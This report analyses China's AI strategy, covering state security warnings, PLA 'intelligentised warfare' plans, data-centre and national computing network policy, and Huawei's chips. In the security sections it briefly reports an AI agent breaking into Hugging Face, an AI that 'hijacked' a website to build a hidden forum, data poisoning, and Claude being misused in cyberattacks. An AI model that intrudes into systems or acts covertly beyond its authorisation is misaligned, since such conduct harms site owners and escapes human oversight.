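The Ministry of State Security said little in public until the summer of 2023, when it opened an account on WeChat, China's main messaging app. It has since posted frequently about foreign spies, careless officials and leaked data. Because the ministry now says more in public generally, a rise in its warnings about AI is poor evidence that it has become more worried about AI.

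Most of Chen's themes had also appeared earlier. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by the internet regulator, opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' politics. After ChatGPT appeared, *A Reshaped World?*, an article by scholars at Huaqiao University, linked leadership in AI to global power and control of information. In August 2025 the MSS warned about "data poisoning", saying that a model's harmful output could rise by 11.2% if 0.01% of its training dataset was false text.

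The alarm about hacking is newer because the models' abilities are new, but Chen was not the first to raise it in China. 网易智能's *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said that China must have its own Mythos. He was launching a product at the time. 360 claimed that its system could find vulnerabilities as well as Mythos and had already found 3,432, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may have been waiting for review, but a count cannot show that the two systems are equally good, because some vulnerabilities are trivial and others open up a whole network.

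The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), puts more weight on the risk of people losing control of AI. CAC official Wang Lihong presented a separate list of five AI risks at a press conference on 1 September 2026. The day after Chen's article, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework. Martin describes it as focused on agents and robots, with "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is guidance and does not bind companies.

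The review in *China Cyberspace* used an American accident to make the same point. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. The magazine wrote that closed American models refused to help because of their safety settings, and that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. OpenAI later admitted that the agent was one of its own models. The story lets the regulator warn about uncontrolled AI while promoting Chinese open models.

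Chen's six risks do not include a model escaping human control. But the ministry evidently follows such cases too, since four days after his article appeared it released details of one in which AI had "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum", according to 中新网's *AI"劫持"网站并偷建"地下论坛" 国安部披露细节* (2026). Chen mostly said more openly and in more detail what Party documents had already implied. The passage on hacking is the best evidence that the ministry's assessment changed, and that change followed a change in the technology.

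### Warning, spying and policing

The warnings are the best documented part of the security services' work on AI because they are meant to be public. They are less reliable as evidence about the threats themselves, because the MSS rarely publishes enough for outsiders to check its claims and a security service has an interest in making threats look urgent.

There is less evidence that the MSS uses AI itself. In December 2023, the New York Times, citing internal memos, reported that the ministry's officers wanted an AI system to build instant dossiers on people of interest around Beijing's embassy district. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic did not publicly link the group to the MSS. Martin adds that leaked technical documents appeared to show a state-backed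 platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and potentially for training AI to support such attacks.

Chen did not discuss China's own operations, and Beijing routinely denies conducting any. His officers probably use the crawlers and profiling tools that he attributes to foreign agencies, but this is an inference. Chinese hackers do not necessarily work for the state. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which Martin describes, covers a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for vulnerabilities and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

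Regulation of the AI industry is well documented, but the MSS plays little public part in it. The CAC leads this work, and companies must pass a security review and register before they launch an AI service for the public. The seven agencies that issued China's rules on generative AI in July 2023 included the CAC, the police ministry, the NDRC and MIIT, but not the MSS. Other departments have since joined the discussion. In November 2025, for example, the vice-minister of justice, Li Mingzheng, and other senior officials called for legal "red lines" for AI (China Daily, 2025).

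The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature expanded in 2023, gives the ministry its strongest formal powers. State security officers can inspect electronic devices and have people barred from leaving the country. Accounts of how often they use these powers on AI companies rely mostly on inference and anonymous reporting.

### Intelligentised warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) was planning for AI before the MSS began talking about it. PLA writers describe modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives the forces engines and armour, "informatisation" connects them with sensors and networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI to help them understand a battle, make decisions and act. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

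In June 2026, the military newspaper *PLA Daily* gave an example in *着力构建智能作战生态* (2026), an article on building an "intelligent combat ecosystem". After a sensor finds an urgent target, software divides up the work:

1. A drone jams the enemy's electronics.
2. A missile unit strikes the target.
3. A reconnaissance aircraft assesses the damage.

People's only role is to approve the plan. The same network would let an air force jet use a target-recognition model built by the army, and would switch to a substitute if the enemy destroyed a sensor or launcher.

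This is what the PLA wants, but the problems described in the same article show that it may be far off. The services have separate reconnaissance, command and strike systems with incompatible data, so one service may detect a target and another may be unable to use the information. Joint missions need several levels of approval and a lot of manual coordination. Human approval could also become a formality. If software has chosen the target, weapon and route in a system built for speed, an officer may have little time or information to decide whether to refuse.

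The PLA's plans for AI also include combat simulation. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its officers have little combat experience to learn from. In *PLA Daily* in November 2026, Li Shuwu proposed using simulations and virtual training grounds to test ideas about future wars and turn military theory into practice.

It is hard to judge how much the leadership shares this enthusiasm. On 30 July 2026, Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernisation. According to Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for political guidance, innovation and meeting the goals set for the PLA's centenary in 2027. The report does not mention AI, but it is a short summary that leaves out a great deal, so the omission is better evidence of the message Xi wanted to send than of the PLA's plans.

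### What the PLA has tried to buy

Purchasing records are a better guide than theory to what the armed forces want, because the buyer has to specify a product and pay for it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, Georgetown University, 2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies had been founded since 2010.

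The PLA can therefore draw on much of China's commercial AI industry, which makes it hard for Washington to cut off military suppliers with a blacklist. But the contract counts do not measure how much AI the PLA has. They leave out secret purchases and give every contract equal weight regardless of value, from small software jobs to parts of weapons. Winning a contract also does not mean the product worked.

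*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals that PLA units issued in 2023 and 2024. The units wanted help with commanders' decisions, combining data from different sensors, tracking ships and satellites, and operating unmanned vehicles. Some also wanted tools to make deepfakes, which Chen accuses hostile forces of using. The requests match the problems that *PLA Daily* describes, but they don't show whether anyone has solved them.

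General-purpose models have also begun to appear in the notices. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The tenders show that the PLA benefits from civilian AI without having to pay for the training. They do not establish that either company works with the armed forces, because both publish open-weight models that the PLA can run without their help.

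Some of the demand is for help with routine office work. At a military technology fair in Beijing in June 2026, a supplier displayed a large-model system for defence researchers that writes text, draws diagrams, checks prototypes and makes PowerPoint slides. *更少“AI幻觉”的战场智多星* ("A battlefield mastermind with fewer 'AI hallucinations'"; Jiao, 2026), a video report on the system, describes a demonstration, not a purchase. But armies do a lot of office work, and AI may spread fastest there.

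### Do the security services drive the strategy?

The case that the security services shape China's AI policy begins with Xi Jinping, who chairs the National Security Commission and has made security part of almost every economic policy. In 2022, the Party promoted Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, to the Politburo, a rare honour for an intelligence chief. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep an AI product off the market, whereas the National Development and Reform Commission can only encourage people to use one. The drive for Chinese chips makes more sense as protection against foreign pressure than as a way to save money, since American chips are better.

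Even so, economic planners have shaped most of the publicly visible programme. The State Council launched AI Plus, with targets for adoption, a year before Chen's article and gave the NDRC a leading role in carrying it out. If the government had built its strategy mainly around the MSS's fears, it would probably have been much slower to get 500 million people using AI or to let companies give their models away.

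The rules on generative AI are a more direct test because both sets of interests had to be settled in one document. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. By July, the NDRC and MIIT had joined as co-issuers, and the final version called for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted research and products not offered to the public in China. The planners, or the companies behind them, won room to develop the technology, while the security side kept its ban on content that threatens the Party's rule.

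Regulators have since talked about AI much as planners do. At a conference in November 2025, the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, said that China would continue to prioritise AI development through 2030 (Li, 2025, *Governance, tech key to healthy AI*). In his article, Chen likewise accepts the goal of rapid development and asks for more supervision along the way.

The security services probably have more influence where foreigners are involved, as with imported chips, data sent abroad and researchers who travel. They may have more influence everywhere than the public record suggests, because the National Security Commission rarely discloses more than the fact that it has met, whereas the NDRC publishes its plans so that companies and local governments will follow them.

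## Data centres and the national computing network

The NDRC's planning affects AI most directly through data centres. The commission began steering them inland in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, mainly because of electricity. Most computing users are near the coast, where land and power cost more, while the north and west have spare land, wind, sun and coal. As AI chips grew scarce, the government adapted the programme to make fuller use of those China already had.

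### East Data, West Computing

In February 2022, China started work on eight national computing hubs containing ten clusters of data centres, according to Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper. Four hubs are close to large markets. Three of these are in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing share the fourth. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have cheaper power and fewer customers. The project is called "East Data, West Computing" because it is meant to send data from the east to machines in the west. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls this approach "infrastructural statecraft", because the state plans energy, sites and hardware together and then invites companies to compete.

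Distance makes the western hubs less useful for tasks that need a fast response, such as stock trading or controlling a machine, but hardly matters for training a model, rendering a film or storing backups. The government's 2023 plan allowed a delay of no more than five milliseconds between critical computing facilities (Zhong, 2023, *Green Plan to Boost Computing Power*). Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so that limit allows about 1,000 kilometres of cable in one direction, before counting equipment delays. Guizhou is roughly 1,500 kilometres from Shanghai.

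Inner Mongolia has attracted computing companies because it is cheap and close to Beijing. Green electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, the air is cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months of the year, and signals reach Beijing within five milliseconds. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there by mid-2026, investing a combined total of over 200 billion yuan.

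### National targets, local building and vouchers

In October 2023, MIIT and five other agencies set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, with 35% of it "intelligent" compute, according to a translation of their plan by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Intelligent compute is the official term for capacity suited to AI, which comes mostly from AI chips rather than ordinary servers or supercomputers. According to Zhong, China's total computing power was 180 EFLOPS in 2022 and 197 EFLOPS by June 2023.

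China's reported computing capacity far exceeded the target. The agencies had in effect asked for 105 EFLOPS of intelligent compute, and MIIT's sector plan for 2026 to 2030 gives the 2025 figure as 1,590 EFLOPS. Much of this gap probably comes from a change in how compute is measured. Recent totals assume 16-bit numbers, while the 2023 target probably assumed 32-bit ones. An Nvidia H100 is about 15 times faster in its 16-bit AI mode than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Comparing the 180 EFLOPS of 2022 with the latest totals therefore greatly overstates China's growth.

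Official estimates of computing capacity also depend on how machines are counted. For 2022, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, estimated 180 EFLOPS by counting the machines in data centres and 302 EFLOPS by adding up six years of equipment sales.

Local governments also set their own targets. In its plan for 2024 and 2025, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, Shenzhen aimed for 14 EFLOPS of general compute at 32-bit precision, 25 EFLOPS of intelligent compute at 16-bit and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing at 64-bit. These figures cannot be meaningfully added together because they are measured at different precisions.

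Smaller cities also joined in. Jiujiang, in the inland province of Jiangxi, subsidises both compute and electricity, and has a two-billion-yuan industrial fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that it had paid out more than half of the fund by June 2026. Jiujiang is outside the eight national hubs, so local enthusiasm evidently continued despite Beijing's efforts to concentrate construction.

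Most of these policies subsidise the supply of compute, but some cities also subsidise demand through compute vouchers. A small company applies to the city for a voucher and rents time at an approved data centre, and the city pays part of the bill. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that at least 17 city governments had promised such vouchers, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000. At $2 an hour for a leading AI chip, $200,000 would rent 100 chips for about six weeks. That is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to train a frontier one. Vouchers also bring customers to local data centres, many of which were badly short of them.

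### Idle data centres

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, says much of the new capacity was built in the wrong place because local officials had regional digitalisation targets to meet. A new data centre counted towards the targets whether or not anyone used it. Officials often built without checking whether the local grid could supply it, whether renewable power was available, or whether the equipment suited AI.

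Estimates of idle capacity are rough. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. In July, Reuters reported utilisation of around 20% to 30%. The two figures agree, but both rest on statements from people in the industry rather than measurements, and they may share sources. They are also dated. Given how many tokens Chinese models were processing by mid-2026, some of the idle capacity has probably come into use since.

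Schaefer also cites the state think tank CAICT, which puts China's "cloud utilization rate" at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that run their own servers instead of renting from cloud providers such as Alibaba or Huawei. The rate therefore seems to measure how widely organisations use the cloud, and it does not mean that 72% of China's machines are idle. It still points to waste, because organisations with small private server rooms cannot lend their spare capacity to others, and they compete with the large cloud companies for the same scarce chips.

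Schaefer thinks this is why Beijing took back control over where data centres go. She reads the government's pledge in the 15th Five-Year Plan to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure" as a reassertion of central authority over local officials. She also argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but can directly improve how the country uses its existing chips. Export controls made using them well more urgent, though badly placed data centres would have wasted money even without the controls.

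### How the national computing network works

The national computing network is the government's main way of putting idle machines to use. It links data centres so that a customer in one place can use spare capacity in another. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) compares this to electricity flowing through a power grid.

MIIT set out the technical details in May 2025 in an action plan for connecting computing power. In simplified form, a job would move through the network like this:

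1. A data centre registers its machines and receives a standard code giving their owner, location, type and specifications.
2. Its software reports through a common interface which machines are free.
3. A customer describes a job, and a regional, industry or national platform looks for machines that suit it.
4. The customer's data travels over a fast link, and the data centre runs the job and charges by the hour of machine or chip time.

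MIIT wanted the standards and platforms in place by 2026, and basic nationwide connection of public computing power by 2028. "Public" means capacity offered to outside customers, so a company can keep machines for its own use off the network.

By September 2026, Xinhua counted more than 70 transmission corridors between hubs and other important regions. The national platform was connecting to local platforms in 31 provincial-level regions, and its marketplace had more than 200 suppliers and over 10,000 business users. These figures show that the network exists, but not how many computing jobs it has moved or whether data centres are busier as a result.

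The comparison with electricity also has limits. A kilowatt-hour from a dam is the same as one from a solar farm, but a program written for Nvidia chips will not run on Huawei's without adaptation. Some customers cannot send their data to a third party's data centre for legal or commercial reasons.

Moving the data is often the easier part. Ten trillion tokens of training text take up about 40 terabytes, which a 400-gigabit link, the speed MIIT wants to deploy, could carry in under 15 minutes. The network is therefore best suited to jobs that fit inside one data centre, such as a hospital analysing scans or a small company adapting a model.

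### What the 15th Five-Year Plan adds

According to Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, under the plan the government will develop clusters at the national hubs and "explore" very large clusters for AI. It will support public bodies that buy computing as a service and companies that lease it. It also wants to site data centres together with clean power and reduce the cost of compute for small and medium-sized firms.

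State purchasing and leasing could considerably reduce waste. An agency that rents compute does not need its own server room, and its payments give a half-empty data centre a steady income. Those payments could also keep a bad data centre open if the city that built it rents from it.

In September 2026, MIIT set a target of raising intelligent compute from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030. The ministry also plans clusters of 10,000 and of 100,000 or more chips, along with data centres for running models close to where people use them, according to CCTV. MIIT promised to monitor data centres automatically and raise their utilisation, but it set no target for utilisation, so a local official can meet the main numerical goal by installing chips that nobody uses.

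The target of 9,800 EFLOPS requires average growth of about 44% a year. China's total capacity grew by 146% in the year to September 2026, and at that pace it would pass the target in early 2028. The planners either expect a sharp slowdown, perhaps because of chip supply, or chose a target they were sure to reach.

### Four trillion yuan, mostly from companies

Computing is one of the "six networks" of infrastructure that the Politburo wants to build, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The Politburo named all six at its meeting on 28 April 2026. On 30 July it called for solid progress on them without listing each one, according to the official summary carried by Yicai.

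A day later, the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that computing networks would receive about 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. The figure is a forecast, not a state budget, and Jiang said the money would come mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The NDRC expects about 5 trillion yuan of investment in underground pipes. The Straits Times cites an estimate by the broker China Securities of more than 26 trillion yuan for all six networks, so computing would account for about 15%.

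Another official figure suggests much slower growth in spending. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that MIIT's plan calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over the same five years. That is less than 3% above the previous five-year total of 3.7 trillion in MIIT's table. The two ministries are clearly counting different things. MIIT's figure covers telecoms operators and larger internet companies, including their mobile and broadband networks, while Jiang was talking about computing alone and did not explain what "direct investment" includes.

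The six networks are also a form of economic stimulus. Xinhua links them to China's efforts to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, and The Straits Times notes that work on underground pipes should create construction jobs during a property slump. This stimulus role gives local governments a new reason to build data centres just as Beijing is trying to restrain such building. Dagong, a Chinese rating agency, advised cities' infrastructure-financing companies to be cautious about computing and stick to supporting facilities and applications. It thought water, pipes and logistics suited them better.

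### Converting the official total into Nvidia chips

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent compute at the end of September 2026, according to an MIIT official quoted in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). The official did not specify the numerical precision, but in November Liu Wenqiang, deputy head of a research institute under MIIT, repeated the figure and said it was for 16-bit calculations (东方财富网, *2030年中国智能算力规模有望冲击10000EFLOPS*, 2026).

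Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second. Dividing the national total by the speed of one chip gives:

2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.6 million H100s

The answer depends heavily on the chip:

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit calculations per second | Number equal to 2,592 EFLOPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 17.5 million |
| A100 | 312 trillion | 8.3 million |
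| H100 or H200 | 989 trillion | 2.6 million |
| B200 | about 2,250 trillion | 1.2 million |

The figure of 2.6 million H100s expresses China's total computing power in H100 equivalents. The actual hardware is a mixture of Nvidia chips, many of them older or weakened for export, and Chinese ones. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for the H100 when half of certain numbers in the calculation are zero. If Chinese data centres report speeds of that kind, the total is equivalent to only 1.3 million H100s.

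Even the lower number is far more than any Chinese developer could use to train one model, because the chips are spread across many facilities. TechNode reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. A facility with 10,000 H100s would have 9.9 EFLOPS, or 0.4% of the national total, and one with 100,000 would have about 4%. Liu's institute expects a single Chinese cluster to pass 100,000 chips between 2026 and 2030, which suggests that few if any had done so by November.

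The national network cannot easily combine these sites to train a single model. During training, chips exchange results constantly, and all of them may have to wait for the slowest. Even the weakened H800 can exchange 400 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. A 400-gigabit channel between cities carries 50 gigabytes a second, an eighth as much, and thousands of chips would have to share it. Operators can run many channels in parallel, and developers have found ways to train with fewer exchanges, but training a model across several cities is still harder than training it in a single building.

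Mixing different chips adds another difficulty. MIIT's 2025 plan lists training one model on 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different types as a research goal. In a list of research tasks for 2026, the government asked for a system that could train on 10,000 chips for 30 days without serious interruption and spend at least 95% of that time on useful work. Chinese systems probably could not yet do this routinely, since the government set it as a goal.

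The official total of 2,592 EFLOPS is better evidence of how much AI China can run than of how large a model it can train. It assumes that every chip runs at full speed, but in training an H100 does useful work at perhaps 40% of its rated speed, so a site with 10,000 of them delivers about 4 EFLOPS. Many chips are also used to answer users' questions, and their owners will not give them up for someone else's training run.

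### The advantage in electricity

China can supply power to new data centres more easily than most countries. Yu puts its energy capacity at twice that of the United States. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University writes in the DigiChina forum that China's annual additions of solar capacity rose from 55 gigawatts in 2021 to 315 gigawatts in 2025, and totalled about 950 gigawatts over the five years.

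AI's electricity demand is small by comparison. If China reached 9,800 EFLOPS with chips as efficient as the H100, the chips would draw about 7 gigawatts, and servers, networking and cooling might double that. The solar panels China installed in 2025 alone produce around 40 gigawatts on average, allowing for night and cloud. Chinese-made chips generally need more power for the same work, so demand would be higher, but electricity is unlikely to stop China from reaching the target.

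The government is also trying to fit data centres around the power supply. It has designated three zones for "computing-electricity coordination", and new data centres at the national hubs must get at least 80% of their power from green sources. MIIT encourages direct lines from wind and solar farms. It also wants new large data centres to use less than 0.2 watts on cooling and other overheads for every watt that reaches the computers. Some training can pause for an hour when power is short. Liu's institute thinks companies could earn back more than 10% of their electricity costs by being flexible in this way by 2030.

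China has twice the generating capacity of the United States, but it also has four times as many people and much more heavy industry to supply, so the extra capacity is not all spare. Power shortages in 2021 led to blackouts, which Wallace suggests may help explain why planners remain cautious about giving up coal. In his view, the Five-Year Plan uses clean power to meet new demand and does little to replace existing coal plants. Yu notes that planners are developing upgraded coal plants in central China alongside data centres. Solar panels produce nothing at night, when many data centres are still busy, so a "green" data centre may need storage or coal power from the grid. Liu's institute expects green power to supply only 55% to 60% of the electricity for China's computing by 2030.

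Cheap electricity also saves little compared with the price of the chips. An H100, with its share of servers and cooling, uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant work. At Inner Mongolia's prices that costs around 4,300 yuan, or $630, while the chip alone cost $25,000 or more when it was new. A competitor paying twice as much for power would spend only another $630 a year on each chip. Plentiful power helps China more by letting it build data centres quickly and by making it affordable to run more chips that are less efficient, provided Chinese companies can make or buy enough of them.

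## Chinese-made AI chips

To sell an AI chip, a company has to design it, have it manufactured, attach fast memory and supply software that customers can use. Chinese companies are good at design. US export controls have made manufacturing and memory much harder, and good software takes years of work with demanding customers.

### Huawei and its rivals

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, launched the Ascend 910 in 2019, then the 910B and 910C, and the Ascend 950 in 2026. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised roughly one new generation a year, each with twice the computing power of the last. In September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of the next chip, the 960, forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

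The 950 comes in two versions because running a model has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's parameters from memory at each step. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and suits prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory and suits decode and training.

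Huawei's best-known rival is Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several internet companies also have their own chips. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reports that Alibaba will spend more on its chip unit, T-Head, in 2027. It also reports that ByteDance will spend more on its own designs while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon, and that Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Customers can choose among competing designers, but the designers all need the same few factories and memory suppliers.

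### Manufacturing without the best machines

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses older machines whose light has a wavelength about 14 times longer. It can still make fine patterns by printing a layer in several passes, but each pass takes time and can introduce errors.

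The research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

Defects also limit how large a chip SMIC can make economically. If defects fall at random, the share of flawless dies (single pieces of silicon) is roughly *e* to the power −*DA*, where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area in square centimetres. The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would be flawless, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason. Its reasoning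 is that TSMC had reportedly made many of the larger dies, although it officially stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

Huawei also sells imperfect dies. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe how the company sorts both processors and memory by quality and pairs the weaker parts with each other. This explains why the 950 has so many variants and means that two chips with the same name may differ in speed.

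The state funds chip manufacturing, partly through its national chip fund, and directs production. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo says that the government works with SMIC, Huawei and other designers to allocate advanced capacity. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were also requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, with exceptions for advanced lines, though this requirement does not appear in any published rule. Huawei had three chip factories under construction in 2025, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Their combined output was expected to exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines at the time.

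The most ambitious project is a Chinese EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, with Huawei coordinating companies and research institutes across the country. The machine filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A useful machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and has to run reliably for months. Chinese contacts told Alvin Wang Graylin at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that a usable domestic machine was about five years away. Epoch AI also expects none before 2030.

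### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is currently an even tighter limit than manufacturing. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main bottleneck in September 2025, and Epoch AI reached the same conclusion a year later. South Korean firms lead the market for HBM, which has been under US export controls since December 2024.

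Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before export controls took effect, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. CXMT began with backing from the city of Hefei and is now raising more money for expansion through a stock market listing. It was starting only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, but the consultancy SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by 2028.

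Huawei avoided ordinary HBM in the 950PR. It calls the chip's memory low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones. The 950PR's memory holds as much data as the 910C's but delivers it half as fast.

Epoch AI projects that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. Most of the 2026 gap would come from memory, because Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM. By 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much, but it would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, up from 2.7 times in 2026. More memory would therefore help Huawei a good deal, but not enough for it to catch up.

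### Software

Developers write AI programs for Nvidia chips using CUDA, a software platform Nvidia has improved for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. After adapting a program to Huawei's Ascend chips, developers often have to tune it again before it runs fast.

Zheng Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, described how a team in Shenzhen ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 chips. The team first used the model to grade other models' answers, then ran a version that could read images on standard tests. It had to make 12 changes to the source code of the software that connects the model to the chips. One fault corrupted the model's output without any error message. Others crashed the system under sustained load, so the team added automatic restarts and turned off several features that would have made it faster.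 In the end, the model's test scores matched or beat those of a reference version. A smaller company might well have given up, though one team's experience with an older chip does not show how common these faults are.

Huawei promised in 2025 to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of that year, so that customers could find and fix problems themselves. Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's 15th Five-Year Plan calls for coordination between the makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications. DeepSeek has since released Ascend versions of several of its own programming tools. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed", whereas Epoch AI puts it years behind CUDA. They may disagree partly because they have different users in mind, since most of Huawei's customers, unlike DeepSeek, lack engineers who can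 rewrite code for a particular chip.

### Joining 8,192 chips together

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting a great many of them. It calls the result a SuperPoD, a group of chips linked closely enough to work like one computer. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei displayed in Shanghai in July 2026 and scheduled for the last quarter of the year, holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Huawei rates each chip at 1 PFLOPS, or a thousand trillion calculations a second, using 8-bit numbers:

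8,192 × 10¹⁵ = 8.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, or about 8 EFLOPS

This matches Huawei's claim of 8 EFLOPS. Each chip is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, which gives the 16 EFLOPS Huawei also advertises. Neither figure is comparable with China's national total of 2,592 EFLOPS, because that total is for 16-bit numbers.

An Nvidia H100 is rated at almost 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits, so the whole system's rated speed equals that of about 4,100 H100s. If the system did useful work at 40% of that speed, it could train the model in the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, in about three weeks. Huawei has not yet shown that customers can reach 40%.

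Xu said the system would have 56.8 times as many processors as a rack that Nvidia planned for 2026, and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor would have about 8.5 times the computing power of an Ascend.

**Power.** SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's earlier 384-chip system drew about 560 kilowatts. At the same rate per chip, 8,192 of the newer chips would draw about 12 megawatts, roughly twice as much as 4,100 H100s with their servers and cooling, though the newer chips may be more efficient. That electricity would cost only about $5 million a year at Inner Mongolia's prices, compared with about $164 million for the chips at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each.

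Huawei's full SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets, 32 of which hold only communications equipment, and covers 1,000 square metres. Copper cables can link two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical fibre. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers: 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in the SuperPoD. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip may have to queue. Programmers therefore have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how much speed is lost when they can't.

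**Reliability.** If each chip and its connections failed once every five years on average, a system of 8,192 chips would have four or five failures a day. Huawei (2026) promotes the SuperPoD by pointing out that training on large conventional clusters is often interrupted. It says the SuperPoD detects a faulty optical path within 100 billionths of a second and switches to another, and that its optical links are 100 times more reliable than before. Only long training runs by customers can test these manufacturer's claims.

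According to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, Huawei originally planned to join 15,488 Ascend 960s in its next system, but at its conference in September 2026 it announced a SuperPoD of 4,096. Experts cited by SETN blame the reduction on shortages of memory and production capacity. Xu admitted at the conference that Huawei could not make enough chips even for customers in China. Smaller systems are also easier to keep running, so supply may not be the only reason.

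### How many chips Huawei makes

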